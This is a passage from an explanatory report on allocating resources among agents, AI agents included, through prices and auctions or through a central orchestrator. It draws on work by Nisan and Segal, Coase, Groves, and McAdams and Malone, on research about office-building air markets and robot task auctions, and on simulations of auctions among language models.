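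The best allocation gives both machines to agent 1, who will pay at most 3 for the pair. But each machine must cost at least 2 to keep agent 2 from wanting it, so the pair must cost at least 4. The scheduler therefore cannot reach the best allocation by adjusting the two prices.

The linear program now needs a variable for every combination of agent and bundle, and its best solution is fractional. Agent 1 gets half of the pair, worth 1.5. Agent 2 gets half of A and half of B, which the program counts as one whole machine, worth 2. The total of 3.5 is more than any real allocation can achieve. Taking turns would not achieve it either. If agent 1 had both machines one night and agent 2 had both the next, agent 2 could use only one of them, and the average would be 2.5 a night. Roughgarden proves that prices for single items can support an allocation exactly when the linear program has a best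 solution in whole numbers, so no such prices exist here.

An orchestrator that has the three values can allocate the machines correctly by comparing 3 with 2. An auction that accepts bids for the pair as a package can too. The problem arises only when the machines are priced one at a time.

A condition that economists call gross substitutes rules this problem out. An agent's values satisfy it if raising the prices of some items never makes the agent drop an item whose price stayed the same. Agent 1 violates it, because it wants both machines when each is priced at 1 but drops A as well as B if B's price rises to 2.50. Alexander Kelso and Vincent Crawford proved in 1982 that supporting item prices exist whenever every agent's values satisfy the condition. Faruk Gul and Ennio Stacchetti later proved a converse, which *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* also sets out.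 For any agent that violates the condition, there are other agents who satisfy it and with whom no supporting prices exist. In the overnight machine example from the start of the report, the agents' values satisfied the condition because the hours were interchangeable and each further hour was worth no more to an agent than the one before.

It is harder to say how often the condition fails in practice, but failing it removes only the guarantee of supporting item prices, which may exist anyway. *Quality of local equilibria in discrete exchange economies* (2018) points out that values satisfying the condition have "zero measure" among all possible values, so a tiny change is enough to break it. The paper concludes that supporting item prices are quite rare, which seems too pessimistic. In *Fast Iterative Combinatorial Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Paul Tosta, Arnold and Brero (2026)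 simulated auctions of twelve items among ten bidders who, much like agent 1, each wanted one particular bundle and nothing less. Supporting item prices existed in 72% of the auctions in the least structured setting, and in 96% to 99.9% in three settings modelled on problems such as scheduling. These shares depend on how the simulator draws its bundles, so an operator would have to check its own jobs.

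Supporting prices can fail to exist even without complementarity. Suppose an agent can use any of several items but has a cap on the total value it can get from them, as when a job can use only so much memory. No item is worth more in combination with others, yet Roughgarden and Inbal Talgam-Cohen proved that, on the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, some markets of such agents have no supporting item prices. If these prices always existed, a program could find the value of the best allocation by repeatedly asking each agent what it would buy at given prices. Agents with capped values can answer quickly, so the program would be fast. But finding the best allocation is as hard as packing boxes into as few bins as possible, which no fast program can do if P ≠ NP.

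### Every efficient procedure reveals prices

When prices for single items are not enough, the operator cannot avoid prices altogether by asking agents better questions. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, proved that any procedure that finds a value-maximising allocation among agents with private information also reveals prices that support it. These prices may differ between agents, and the price of a bundle need not equal the sum of the prices of its parts.

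The example with two machines shows why. Suppose an orchestrator questions both agents and they answer honestly. Agent 1 says that having both machines is worth at least 2.5 more to it than having anything less. Agent 2 says that no bundle is worth more than 2.5 to it. The orchestrator can now give both machines to agent 1 without learning the 3 or the 2. But the replies also provide enough information to set prices that lead to the same allocation. If agent 1 is charged 2.5 for the pair and nothing for a single machine, and agent 2 is charged 2.5 for one machine or both, agent 1 chooses the pair and agent 2 chooses nothing.

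The general proof builds prices in the same way. The agents' messages leave a range of possible values for each agent. Because no agent can see another's values when it answers, the chosen allocation must be the best for every combination of these possible values. Each agent's price for an alternative allocation is the largest gain from switching to it that the messages leave possible. The proof does not involve lying, so it applies in full to agents with a shared objective.

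Nisan and Segal conclude that any efficient mechanism is "essentially" a price mechanism. That includes the orchestrator in the example, even though it never charged anyone and its questions need not have mentioned prices. They also show that if the agents' values could be anything, a procedure that always finds the best allocation has to reveal a price for every possible bundle, even with only two agents. With *L* different items there are 2ᴸ − 1 bundles, so thirty items would require more than a billion numbers, as many as one agent's complete report. Markets and orchestrators both face this limit, because a posted price list would be just as long and the bound covers every sequence of questions an orchestrator could ask.

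The operator can avoid the communication bound if it knows something about the values in advance, because the bound comes from the number of different values an agent might have. If every agent's values follow from a short rule, such as "any two machines on the same rack are worth 5", the agent can send the rule. Computing the best allocation may still be hard. When each agent wants a single bundle, the messages are tiny, but finding the best allocation is NP-hard, like the general team problem. Nisan and Segal still considered communication the tighter limit in practice, because by 2006 software could already solve such problems exactly for hundreds of items.

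### Why a rough answer can be cheap

Settling for less than the best helps a great deal in some settings and hardly at all in others. When values can be anything, an operator with two agents can guarantee half of the maximum value by giving everything to the agent that values the whole lot more, which takes two numbers. To guarantee any more than half, Nisan and Segal show, the agents may have to exchange an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of items. For 40 items it comes to about 16 gigabytes, or 164 years of continuous typing. (Software agents could send that much in minutes, but every ten further items multiply it by about a thousand.)

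The prospects improve once the operator can rule some values out:

| What the operator knows about values | Guaranteeing the best allocation | Guaranteeing an approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A price for every bundle | 1/*N* of the maximum with *N* numbers, for *N* agents |
| Each item adds less, the more an agent already has | Exponentially many numbers | Half the maximum with one number per agent per item |
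| The items are identical | At least one number per item | Any chosen percentage, with data proportional to the logarithm of the number of items |
| Gross substitutes | Moderate, with one price per item | Moderate |

The guarantee of half in the second row comes from a simple procedure. The operator goes through the items in a fixed order and gives each one to the agent that reports the largest extra benefit from it. With ten agents and 40 items, the agents report only 400 numbers. An orchestrator can run this procedure as well as an auctioneer can. Half is the guaranteed minimum, and the typical result may well be better.

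These are mostly worst-case results. Nisan and Segal also prove that average communication is exponential for certain probability distributions over values, but they do not claim that those distributions are realistic. So the bounds rule out a general-purpose method that always works, but they are much weaker evidence about a team whose jobs resemble last week's.

Agents can also communicate less by exchanging several short messages instead of sending one long one. *Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction* (Dobzinski, Nisan and Oren, 2013) studies *n* agents who each want one item from a private list. If every agent sends the planner one short message and the planner then decides, the share of the best matching that the planner can guarantee shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. An auction does far better with messages just long enough to name an item. In each round, every unmatched agent names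 an item picked at random from its favourites at current prices. Each named item goes to one of the agents that named it, and its price rises a little. The number of rounds needed to get within a chosen percentage of the best matching grows only with the logarithm of *n*.

Dobzinski and colleagues offer this as support for Hayek, but they compare the auction with a planner who hears from each agent only once. They acknowledge that a planner who can go back and forth with the agents can simulate a market, and they leave such planners out of the comparison. Their theorem is therefore an argument for repeated communication, which an orchestrator can carry out. It also matters little for ten agents with short lists, since each can send its whole list.

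### What the bidding costs

Exchanging prices and bids can take a long time in large auctions. Canada's 2014 auction of radio spectrum took 108 rounds over 22 business days, as Paul Tosta and colleagues note. Auctioneers can raise prices faster to save rounds, but then they may overshoot the right prices and produce a worse allocation.

More rounds do not always help, either. In *Prices, Bids, Values*, Soumalias, Heiss and colleagues (2024) distinguish demand questions, which ask an agent which bundle it would choose at posted item prices, from value questions, which ask what a given bundle is worth to it. They prove that in some auctions no number of demand questions can secure much more than half of the maximum value, even if the agents also report the true value of every bundle they chose. The best allocation in such cases includes a bundle that its recipient would not choose at any item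 prices, so that bundle is never the answer to a demand question.

The design by Soumalias and colleagues uses both demand questions and value questions. It begins with 40 demand questions, because each answer picks out a bundle worth having from a huge number of possibilities. A program then fits a model of each agent's values, finds a promising allocation and asks the agents how much they value their parts of it. In simulations based on the Canadian auction, with 100 questions per bidder, the design lost 4.8% of the maximum value. A leading method using only demand questions lost 6.9%, and one using only value questions lost 7.8%. Starting with value questions and moving to demand questions afterwards was up to 5 percentage points worse in the settings they tested. They call the result an auction, but the second stage looks a lot like an orchestrator interviewing its agents after using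 prices to find out what to ask about.

Researchers have since tried to choose better prices. Paul Tosta and colleagues show that the price most likely to end an auction at once can be the wrong one to post. In their smallest example, two bidders value one item at 2 and 1, at 4 and 3, or at 6 and 5, with probabilities of 25%, 35% and 40%. A price ends the auction if it lies between the two values. Starting at 5 is most likely to end it immediately, but if that fails, nobody has bid, and the auctioneer can't tell which of the two lower pairs is the true one. Starting near 3.5 is slightly less likely to succeed, but if it fails, the auctioneer sees either no bidders or two and knows what to post next. This reduces the average from 1.85 rounds to 1.65.

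A neural network trained on simulated auctions learned this trick by itself. In the larger simulations, with twelve items, it chose all the prices for an auction in 5 to 35 milliseconds, using 300 to 900 times less computation than an established statistical method. Its success rate was up to 2.5 percentage points lower, and in three of the four settings it needed more rounds, for example 8.0 instead of 4.5. This trade makes sense only if computing prices takes longer than responding to them, and the opposite seems more likely when the bidders are language models.

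The reason is that someone has to work out the bids. Twelve items form 4,095 bundles, and an agent that takes ten seconds to value each one would need more than eleven hours. Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, reduced the number of questions by putting a language model between each bidder and the auction. The model reads a description of the situation, asks the bidder an open question in ordinary language, and estimates the values of bundles the bidder has not been asked about. It then cuts those estimates by a quarter to avoid bidding more than the bidder would want to pay. The best version came close to an efficient allocation with up to a fifth of the questions that a classical method needed. However, the bidders were also language models, playing people from written descriptions, and a model's answers may be easier for another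 model to predict than a person's. The saving also applies only to questions put to the bidder, because the intermediary still has to estimate the value of every bundle.

Bertsekas describes versions of his auction in which agents bid at unpredictable times without waiting for one another, using prices that may be out of date, and still reach a correct result. But the table of benefits stays fixed throughout. If a new fault report arrives halfway through and changes what the repair is worth, the prices have to adjust again. Even without such changes, eight rounds with agents that take ten seconds to answer would last 80 seconds. That delay hardly matters before a six-hour job, but it is longer than many of the tasks that language-model agents hand to one another.

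## Theory of incentives: firms, managers and agents that share a goal

Working out prices and bids takes effort even when nobody has a reason to lie. *The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) used this kind of cost to explain why firms exist. Economists of the time described prices as coordinating the economy without anyone in charge. That description did not explain why a worker who moves between departments usually does so because a manager orders it, regardless of any change in relative prices.

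Coase answered that using prices has costs. Someone has to find out the relevant prices, then negotiate a contract for each exchange. A long-term contract saves some of this work, but buyers often can't say in advance exactly what they will need. A firm replaces many contracts with one, in which an employee agrees to follow later directions within certain limits. Giving orders also has costs. As a firm takes on more transactions, each extra one may become harder to organise, and the manager may make more mistakes about where resources would do the most good. Coase concluded that a firm tends to grow until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market or in another firm.

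The same comparison applies inside a firm. Coase noted that a department store's management can assign floor space to the different sections or let them bid for it. Both methods would keep much of their cost even if everyone were loyal. Loyal section heads would still have to work out what each space was worth to them, and a loyal manager could still allocate it badly. So his argument still applies to agents that share a goal, but it doesn't establish which method is cheaper. Better communication doesn't settle this either. The telephone made it easier both to manage and to trade at a distance, so its effect on the size of firms depended on which cost fell more. The same is true of language models, which can write a bid or read a report in seconds.

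### Why a firm cannot simply copy the market

Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, asked why one firm doesn't absorb the whole economy. It seems that a firm could buy its suppliers, let each one run as before, and step in only when coordination would bring a gain. It would then never do worse than the separate companies and would sometimes do better, so it ought to keep buying companies. The puzzle resembles the earlier argument that a planner can copy any market, with a chief executive as the planner.

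His explanation is that the arrangement depends on four promises, none of which enforces itself:

- The buyer promises that the acquired unit will keep its own profits, so that its managers have as much reason to work hard as before.
- The unit's managers promise to take good care of equipment that they no longer own.
- The buyer promises to overrule them only when this brings an overall gain.
- The buyer promises to report that gain honestly and divide it as agreed.

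The buyer now controls the accounts, so it can set depreciation and internal prices to shift profit away from the unit. Neglected maintenance is discovered late and is hard to prove. An internal market is open to similar abuse, because a division that trades at internal prices has to trust the headquarters that keeps the accounts.

Foss (2006), in *Is Selective Intervention Really “Impossible”?*, objects that most of this shows that mergers weaken incentives, not that selective intervention is costly in itself. He sees a more direct problem in that intervention may break commitments, such as a promise to reward an innovation in full. He also notes that the comparison with markets assumes that courts enforce promises between companies well. Where they don't, promises may be more reliable within a firm than between firms.

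A shared goal removes the difficulty with three of the four promises. An agent that wants nothing for itself works hard without keeping its profits, looks after equipment whoever owns it, and has no share of the gains to lose. The promise about intervention is still difficult, because an orchestrator with the right goal may misjudge when stepping in would help, but selective intervention is much more feasible among such agents than among companies. A version of the accounting problem can also return if agents learn from their profits, because an operator that keeps overruling trades or adjusting accounts makes profit a worse guide to which agents do useful work.

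### When honest reports need a payment

Groves (1973) observed in *Incentives in Teams* that a true team has no incentive problem, because its members have no conflict of interest. If an orchestrator asks them what an hour of machine time is worth, they answer as truthfully as they can. Such a team therefore gains nothing from incentive compatibility, which means that each agent does best for itself by reporting truthfully.

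Incentive theory starts to matter when agents share a goal only in name. Their incentives may have drifted from that goal because they are judged on local results, as people were at the manufacturer Disco and in the English health service (both covered in a later section), or because training rewarded an imperfect proxy for the goal. Or the agents may have different owners, each of whom wants its own model to get the work.

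Groves looked for pay rules that would make self-interested managers behave like a team. He first considered two familiar ones. Under the first, an employer pays only those who make the right decision, so it has to know what the right decision was. Under the second, everyone gets a share of total profit. This requires much less information, but one person's bad decision also reduces the pay of those who performed well.

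His own scheme is for units that are linked only through the decisions of the organisation's head, and whose local conditions vary independently. Each unit keeps its own payoff. The head then adds the amount that the others can expect to earn, given all the messages, and subtracts a constant:

own payoff + expected payoff of the others − constant.

The first two terms add up to the organisation's expected payoff, and the unit can't influence the third. The unit therefore gains from sending a message only if the organisation gains too.

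For example, two divisions might want the same machine, which is worth 6 to the first and 9 to the second. If the machine is free and the managers' pay depends on divisional results, both will exaggerate its value to them. Under the scheme, leaving out the constant, the second division gets 9 from the machine if it wins, and a payment of 6, the machine's value to the first division, if it loses. So it wants to win whenever the machine is worth more than 6 to it, which is exactly when the organisation wants it to win.

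Those payments would be expensive, but the head can recover them by subtracting from each division whatever the others could have achieved without it. This amount doesn't depend on the division's own report either. For the second division it is 6, which leaves 9 − 6 = 3 if it wins and nothing if it loses. In effect, it pays 6 for the machine. The first division loses and pays nothing. The second division's gain of 3 equals the organisation's gain from having that division, since the machine would have produced only 6 without it. If the first division claimed a value of 10, it would win and pay 9 for something worth 6, leaving both itself and the organisation 3 worse off. With one machine, the scheme is a second-price auction.

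In Groves and Radner's resource allocation model, these payments are the prices mentioned earlier, which depend on the quantity delivered. Enterprises generally face different prices, and if they are all identical, each gets a quantity discount. So the payments that make profit-seekers act as a team may be very different from a single market price that everyone faces.

An operator that writes the scoring rule for all its agents has the simpler option of scoring each one on the whole team's result. This removes the reason to lie but makes credit assignment harder, because an agent in a team of 50 learns little about its own work from a total that also depends on 49 others. Payments are more useful when the agents belong to somebody else, provided those agents respond to money.

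### A market of factories and salespeople

McAdams and Malone (2005), in *Internal Markets for Supply Chain Capacity Allocation*, asked when a large firm could run its production through an internal market. They started from a scenario developed with the chipmaker Intel, in which plant managers sell rights to future output and salespeople buy those rights to serve customers. They proved that the market maximises the firm's profit if marginal costs rise with output, marginal revenues fall with sales, and seven further conditions hold:

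1. Production has no fixed costs.
2. The cost and revenue of each good don't depend on the other goods.
3. One unit's output or sales don't affect another's costs or revenues.
4. The firm sells goods in the period in which it makes them.
5. Employees care only about their pay.
6. The firm learns each unit's total costs and revenues before it sets pay.
7. Trading leaves no profitable trade undone.

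The theorem depends mostly on the seventh condition, which assumes that the market finds every gain from trade. With that assumed, the theorem follows from a standard result in economics. McAdams and Malone treat the theorem as a baseline and devote most of the paper to what goes wrong when the conditions fail.

A manager with market power may refuse profitable trades. In one example, a factory manager, Frank, has no production costs. One store manager would pay 3 for a unit and another would pay 1. Frank earns 2 if he sells to both at a price of 1, but 3 if he sells one unit at a price of 3. He therefore charges 3, and the firm loses a sale worth 1.

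The remedy is to pay Frank on the whole firm's profit, but then he stops caring about prices. He will accept 50 for a unit that costs 150 to make if a store manager can sell it for 200, because the firm gains 50 whatever price he gets. The store manager, whose pay still depends on her own trading profit, then earns a bonus on 150. To prevent this, McAdams and Malone suggest that Frank should only report his costs and that a program should trade for him. His role is then much the same as that of an agent that sends honest reports to an orchestrator.

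Collusion requires a different remedy. Several factory managers might agree to cut output to push up the internal price. If the firm pays each manager on the difference between their own profit and their peers' average, the agreement lowers its members' pay, because factories outside it get the higher price without cutting output. But this scheme also rewards managers when their peers do badly. That rivalry conflicts with the remedy for market power, which gives managers a shared goal, so a firm that wants to prevent both problems has to compromise.

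Stores can also compete away profits that the firm would have earned as a single seller. Suppose that customers buy 10 − *p* units at a price of *p*, and that each unit costs 2 to make. A manager in charge of all sales would charge 6, sell four units and earn 16. Many small stores that ignore their effect on one another would drive the price down to 2, sell eight units and earn nothing. A tax of 200% on internal purchases would restore the profit of 16, but the firm would have to know the demand or find the right tax by trial and error.

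When production has a fixed cost, there may be no price that covers it, even if production is worthwhile. Suppose a production run costs 10 to set up and nothing more per unit, and two stores each want one unit, which they value at 8 and 3. The run is worthwhile because its value of 11 exceeds its cost, but a price of 3 brings in only 6, and a price of 8 brings in only 8. McAdams and Malone would let the managers trade provisionally, say at 3, and announce what they would gain or lose if the run took place. The stores would gain 5 and 0, and the factory would lose 4. Under a version of Groves's scheme, a factory that cancels the run must pay the 5 that the stores would lose, so it does better to go ahead. The stores could force a wasteful run by exaggerating their gains together, but the firm can discourage this by cutting the pay of managers whose forecasts prove inaccurate. With five factories,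 the scheme might need 31 provisional markets, one for every combination of factories that could operate.

A firm needs few of these devices if its managers already share its goal. In the last example, the managers could report the values and the set-up cost to an orchestrator, which would compare 11 with 10.

### What self-interested bids can lose

Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, worked out how much value can be lost when self-interested AI agents bid to answer users' prompts. An agent's value for a prompt is its expected reward for the answer minus the cost of producing it. The highest bidder pays its bid, answers the prompt and collects the reward. An agent that bid its full value would expect to gain nothing by winning, so a profit-seeking agent bids less.

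Low bids do no harm as long as the best agent still wins. But suppose a prompt is worth 10 to one agent and 8 to another. If the first expects weak competition and bids 6, while the second bids 7, the second gets the prompt and the group loses 2 points of value.

The price of anarchy measures this loss in the worst case by comparing the value achieved in the worst equilibrium with the best achievable value. In an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing how it bids. Earlier work had shown that a first-price auction always achieves at least 1 − 1/*e* of the best value, or about 63%. If the agents' values vary independently, the guarantee rises to 1 − 1/*e*², or 86.5%.

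Strong competition also improves the guarantee. Let *V* be the expected value of the best agent for a prompt, and suppose that at least two agents always value the prompt at α*V* or more. Their rivalry keeps the winning bid, and with it the winner's value, at α*V* or above. The auction also secures at least 1 − 1/*e* of the remaining (1 − α)*V*. The guaranteed share is therefore

α + (1 − α)(1 − 1/*e*) = (1 − 1/*e*) + α/*e*.

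If a rival always values the prompt at half the expected top value, α is ½ and the guarantee is about 82%. The guarantee is fragile when only two agents are strong. If both reach 90% of *V* on only nine prompts in ten, it falls back to about 63%. With sixteen such agents, it is about 84%.

To see how large the losses would be in practice, Trivedi and colleagues simulated auctions among 110 language models. They used a dataset of more than 30,000 prompts with scored answers. No language model placed a bid. Instead, they estimated each model's chance of answering a prompt correctly from similar prompts, subtracted a cost based on the model's size, and computed how a profit-seeking bidder with that value would behave. They also sorted the prompts into 20 groups, to compare the auction with simpler rules:

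| Rule for assigning prompts | Share of best value, all prompts | Share in the rule's worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Auction, typical equilibrium | 99.2% | 96.0% |
| Auction, equilibrium chosen to be bad | 98.8% | 93.0% |
| Best model for each group | 89.4% | 64.0% |
| One model for everything | 78.1% | 6.0% |

Losses can be larger in small markets. When one strong general model competed with three weaker, specialised ones, the auction lost 5.1% of the best value in an unfavourable equilibrium. In a similar market with two strong general models, it lost 0.8%.

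Bidding beats the router in the table because the bidders had better information. They had an estimate for each prompt, whereas the router had only the prompt's group. An orchestrator with the bidders' estimates would choose the highest one every time and score 100% by definition. Better information therefore adds 10.6 points here, and self-interested bidding loses 0.8 of them. The simulation also treats every estimate as correct, so any loss from agents misjudging their own abilities would be additional.

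A company that owns all the bidders could therefore create a problem for itself by training each one to maximise its own auction profit. It would do better to have them bid their full estimated values. The right agent then wins whether it pays its own bid, the second-highest bid or nothing. A platform that buys from outside providers usually can't count on them to bid honestly, so a loss of only about 1% is reassuring. The platform can also strengthen the guarantee by entering its own model at a publicly announced value, which sets a minimum for the winning bid.

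### Copies with the same values

Companies may soon employ many copies of one AI, all loyal to the same person. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argued that such a company would avoid almost all the coordination costs that come from differences in values, such as monitoring, costly signalling and trades that fail because people hide what they know. He wrote that coordination costs among people grow faster than the number of people involved, which eventually stops companies from growing. He saw no efficiency reason why copies of one AI shouldn't run the whole economy. In the comments, he added that copies can ask one another for information and expect honest answers.

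Rohin Shah replied that moving information takes effort even when values are shared, and that different parts of a system may be good at different things. In his experience of large companies, the trouble was that the company's plan was too large and complex for him to understand easily, rather than that his aims conflicted with the company's. Dai thought that such problems were much smaller than those caused by conflicting values, and Shah became more convinced of this as they talked. But Dai remained somewhat uncertain, because the economist Robin Hanson had remarked that coordination can be quite poor even when values match perfectly.

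Dai still kept internal prices. He suggested that each division could run like a separate company, under a chief executive who looks for rare opportunities to gain by coordinating the divisions. This is Williamson's selective intervention, with shared values in place of the four promises. The divisions would charge one another efficient prices, equal to marginal cost, instead of the prices that would earn each division the most.

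For software, the difference can be large. Suppose one agent holds the only copy of an index, and nine others each want one lookup, worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9. The lookups take almost no resources to provide, and at a price near zero all nine would happen. If the agent with the index maximises its own revenue, it charges 5, so the four least valuable lookups don't happen and the team loses 10 of a possible 45. Other agents may also waste storage on private copies of the index.

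Shah also worried that divisions of one huge company would no longer face the competition that shows who does a job well. Dai answered that separate accounts would still reveal which divisions lose money, though he admitted that a division's benefits to the rest of the company may be tricky to judge. For example, the index earns almost nothing at the efficient price but produces 45 points of value, so an operator that closed unprofitable agents would close it.

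Both accepted that the argument for copies doesn't cover a collection of AI services each optimised for a different task, because the services' aims may conflict. Even true copies begin to know different things as soon as they start work. A copy that has spent three hours reading a program's code knows things that a copy writing the manual doesn't.

### Can machines centralise local knowledge?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, who expect AI to shift control towards the centre, offer a model of when this would be efficient. In the model, managers and a headquarters invest effort, and the results depend on who owns the assets. When headquarters directs the assets jointly, coordination multiplies the value of extra effort by λ. Without headquarters, a manager can realise only a fraction α of what the same effort would produce with its help. If local knowledge can't leave the manager, local ownership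 is better. Once that knowledge can move, and if headquarters can keep track of only *K* out of *N* similar units, central ownership is sure to be better when

λ > (*N*/*K*)(1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With eleven units and α = ½, λ must exceed 4.4 to meet the condition if headquarters can follow only four units. If it can follow all eleven, a λ of 1.6 is enough. AI makes the condition easier to meet by raising *K*, the number of units headquarters can follow.

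Part of the model doesn't apply to agents with a shared goal. Local ownership encourages managers to learn about local conditions because it gives them something to fall back on if bargaining with headquarters fails. Agents that aren't bargaining over the proceeds don't need this encouragement. Whether they should decide locally depends on how easily they can communicate what they know and how quickly someone has to act.

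Knowledge can be hard to centralise even when it is digital. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig wrote in 2025 that a model could consider up to about a million tokens of text at once. Twenty agents that each fill a fifth of that space hold four million tokens between them, so a coordinator built from the same model couldn't take in everything they had read. The agents would have to summarise it, and might leave out the detail that mattered. A model with more space would help the coordinator, but it would also let the agents read more.

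Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list other limits. Models trained on past data can fail in rare situations. Signals take time to travel, so a rover on Mars must often act without waiting for instructions. Even machines can't write contracts for every contingency, so some agent may need the authority to deal with surprises on the spot. They expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy, and cite studies in which teams of language models often did no better than a single model.

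Their historical example is the cookie chain Mrs. Fields. In the 1980s its headquarters used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples, and the shop managers carried out the plan. The system shows that a firm could centralise decisions that seem to depend on the person behind the counter. It is weaker evidence that centralising them helped the shops do better, since stronger managers with more freedom might have sold just as many cookies.

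Where the limits do apply, they are reasons to decide locally, which does not require prices. The rover can follow rules it received before launch, and an agent with little time can act on a standing instruction. Prices become more useful when many local decisions draw on the same scarce resource, because each agent then needs to know how much the others would lose if it took another unit.

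## Simulations: heating a building and sending out robots

Cold air in an office building on a hot afternoon is a scarce resource of this kind, since whatever one office takes is lost to the offices further along the duct. In the early 1990s, Bernardo Huberman and Scott Clearwater of the research centre Xerox PARC built a system in which offices traded cold air. Clearwater's (1995) patent, *Auction-based control system for energy resource management in a building*, describes how each room bids according to the gap between its actual and desired temperature, and a central computer settles the sales. The system ran regularly as part of a real building's energy management.

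Huberman and Clearwater defended the market with an argument much like Hayek's. They granted that a controller with a perfect model of the building could run it optimally, but argued that such knowledge is seldom available, whereas each room's conditions are easy to observe locally. Their claim is easier to test than Hayek's because the offices all share one measurable goal and engineers already know how to build a central controller.

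### An auction for cold air

Ygge and Akkermans (1999), in *Decentralized Markets versus Central Control*, rebuilt the market in a simulation of 100 offices along one air duct, with outdoor temperatures of up to 35°C. In this market, each office first computes

t = (own target ÷ own temperature) × (average temperature ÷ average target).

An office with *t* above 1 is cooler, relative to its target, than the building as a whole, so it offers to sell some of its air, while an office with *t* below 1 tries to buy. The further *t* is from 1, the more the office trades. A second formula sets the bid price from the temperatures and an amount of play money, and the auctioneer picks the price that brings supply closest to demand.

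Huberman and Clearwater measured success by the standard deviation of the offices' temperature errors. For comparison, Ygge and Akkermans gave each office its own conventional controller, which adjusted the vent every minute in proportion to the current error. With unlimited cold air, such a controller kept the office within 0.06°C of its target temperature. When air was limited, the offices near the inlet got what they needed and those at the far end got too little. Under this limit, the market did at least ten times better than the independent controllers, as Huberman and Clearwater had claimed.

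Ygge and Akkermans next removed the market's parts one at a time, retuning the trade volumes each time. Fixing the play money at a very high value changed nothing, and neither did having every seller ask 10 and every buyer offer 100, whatever the temperature. Finally they removed the auction, so that each office took or gave up the amount it would have bid for. The spread of errors fell to about a tenth of the market's.

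Some of this last gain came from offices giving up air that no other office took. With a target of 20°C, an office at 19°C offers about 10% more air than an office at 21°C tries to buy, so in the auction some sellers find no buyer and stay too cool. Without the auction, they can give up the air anyway, which evens out the temperature errors but may leave the building warmer. The measure doesn't penalize the extra warmth, and would give a perfect score to a building in which every office was ten degrees too hot.

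The market's success came from the two averages in the formula for *t*. Before any bidding began, each office already knew how the rest of the building was doing, whereas the independent controllers knew only their own temperatures. The original comparison had thus changed both the information and the method of allocation. A fair test gives a conventional controller the same averages, so that it adjusts the air by

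β × (own error − average error),

where β is a constant that sets how strongly it reacts. These adjustments add up to zero across the building, so the controller can't exploit the loophole. It did about ten times better than Huberman and Clearwater's market, and engineers have standard methods for checking that such a controller is stable.

### A price in place of an average

Ygge and Akkermans then designed a second market, in which offices know only their own temperatures. Each office works out the change in air it would make if air were unlimited, φ = β × (own error). It sends the auctioneer a demand schedule, φ − *cp*, which gives the change it wants at any price *p*. The constant *c* is the same for all offices. The auctioneer finds the price at which the changes add up to zero, so that *cp* equals the average of φ, and each office receives

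φ − (average φ) = β × (own error − average error).

The controller with the averages would do exactly the same. Suppose three offices are 3 degrees too warm, 1 degree too warm and 1 degree too cool, and β and *c* are both 1. Their initial demands are for changes of +3, +1 and −1, but there is no extra air. At a price of 1, their demands become +2, 0 and −2. The controller subtracts the average error, also 1, and gets the same result.

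| Method | What each office uses | Spread of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Independent controllers | Own temperature | At least 10 times the first market's |
| Huberman and Clearwater's market | Own temperature and building averages | 1 (reference) |
| Conventional controller with averages | Own temperature and building averages | About a tenth |
| Second market | Own temperature and the price | About a tenth |

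Ygge and Akkermans summed up the result as "local information plus market communication produces global control". The equivalence assumes that no vent is fully open or closed, that offices take the price as given, and that air can be transferred freely between offices, which isn't quite true along a duct.

The market still needs a central auctioneer, however. Since β and *c* are known, the auctioneer can work out each office's temperature error from its demand schedule. A central controller could ask for that error directly and send back the average, with no more communication. So the result shows that a price can replace global data in the offices, but not that the building can do without a centre that collects information from all of them.

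Ygge and Akkermans warned against using scattered information as an argument for markets when conventional methods are available. They saw more promise in practical advantages, such as adding or removing offices without redesigning the whole system. If rooms respond differently to cold air, each office can also account for its own response when setting its demand. Their simulation had a fixed set of identical offices, so it tested neither advantage.

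Prices may be more useful when the building trades in an outside market. In a later design from PNNL, a US national laboratory, zones of a building bid for cooled air, and the equipment that supplies it bids for electricity on a power market. The zones' demand can then respond to conditions on the grid.

### Two robots and four targets

Dividing visits to scattered places among robots is harder, because the travel that one visit adds depends on the robot's other visits. Many auctions for robot teams descend from the contract net, a protocol that Reid Smith published in 1980. An agent announces a task, others bid for it, and the announcer awards it to the best bidder.

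*The Power of Sequential Single-Item Auctions for Agent Coordination* (Koenig, Tovey and colleagues, 2006) describes a version that awards one target per round. Each robot bids the distance that a target would add to its shortest route through the targets it has already won, and the lowest bid wins. All the robots then bid again on the remaining targets. They don't need an auctioneer, since every robot can hear the bids and identify the lowest.

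For example, two robots stand in a corridor, robot 1 at 0 metres and robot 2 at 20 metres. Targets A, B, C and D are at 7, 9, 11 and 23 metres. The objective is to minimise the team's total travel, and the robots don't have to return.

| Round | Robot 1 bids | Robot 2 bids | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 7, B 9, C 11, D 23 | A 13, B 11, C 9, D 3 | D to robot 2 |
| 2 | A 7, B 9, C 11 | A 16, B 14, C 12 | A to robot 1 |
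| 3 | B 2, C 4 | B 14, C 12 | B to robot 1 |
| 4 | C 2 | C 12 | C to robot 1 |

The winning bids add up to 14 metres, which is the robots' total travel distance and the minimum possible. After Robot 1 wins A, its bid for B drops from 9 to 2 because B is just beyond A. After Robot 2 wins D, its bid for C rises from 9 to 12 because D lies in the opposite direction.

If the robots had bid on all four targets at once, C would have gone to robot 2, and the total would have been 24 metres. In larger teams, simultaneous bidding can be much worse. Koenig and colleagues describe a row of five robots facing a row of five targets, with 100 metres between the rows and 1 metre between neighbours. Every robot crosses to the target opposite, for a total of 500 metres, although one robot could visit all five targets in 104 metres. Bidding on every possible bundle of targets would lead to the best plan, but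 it is impractical with many targets.

### What the guarantees require

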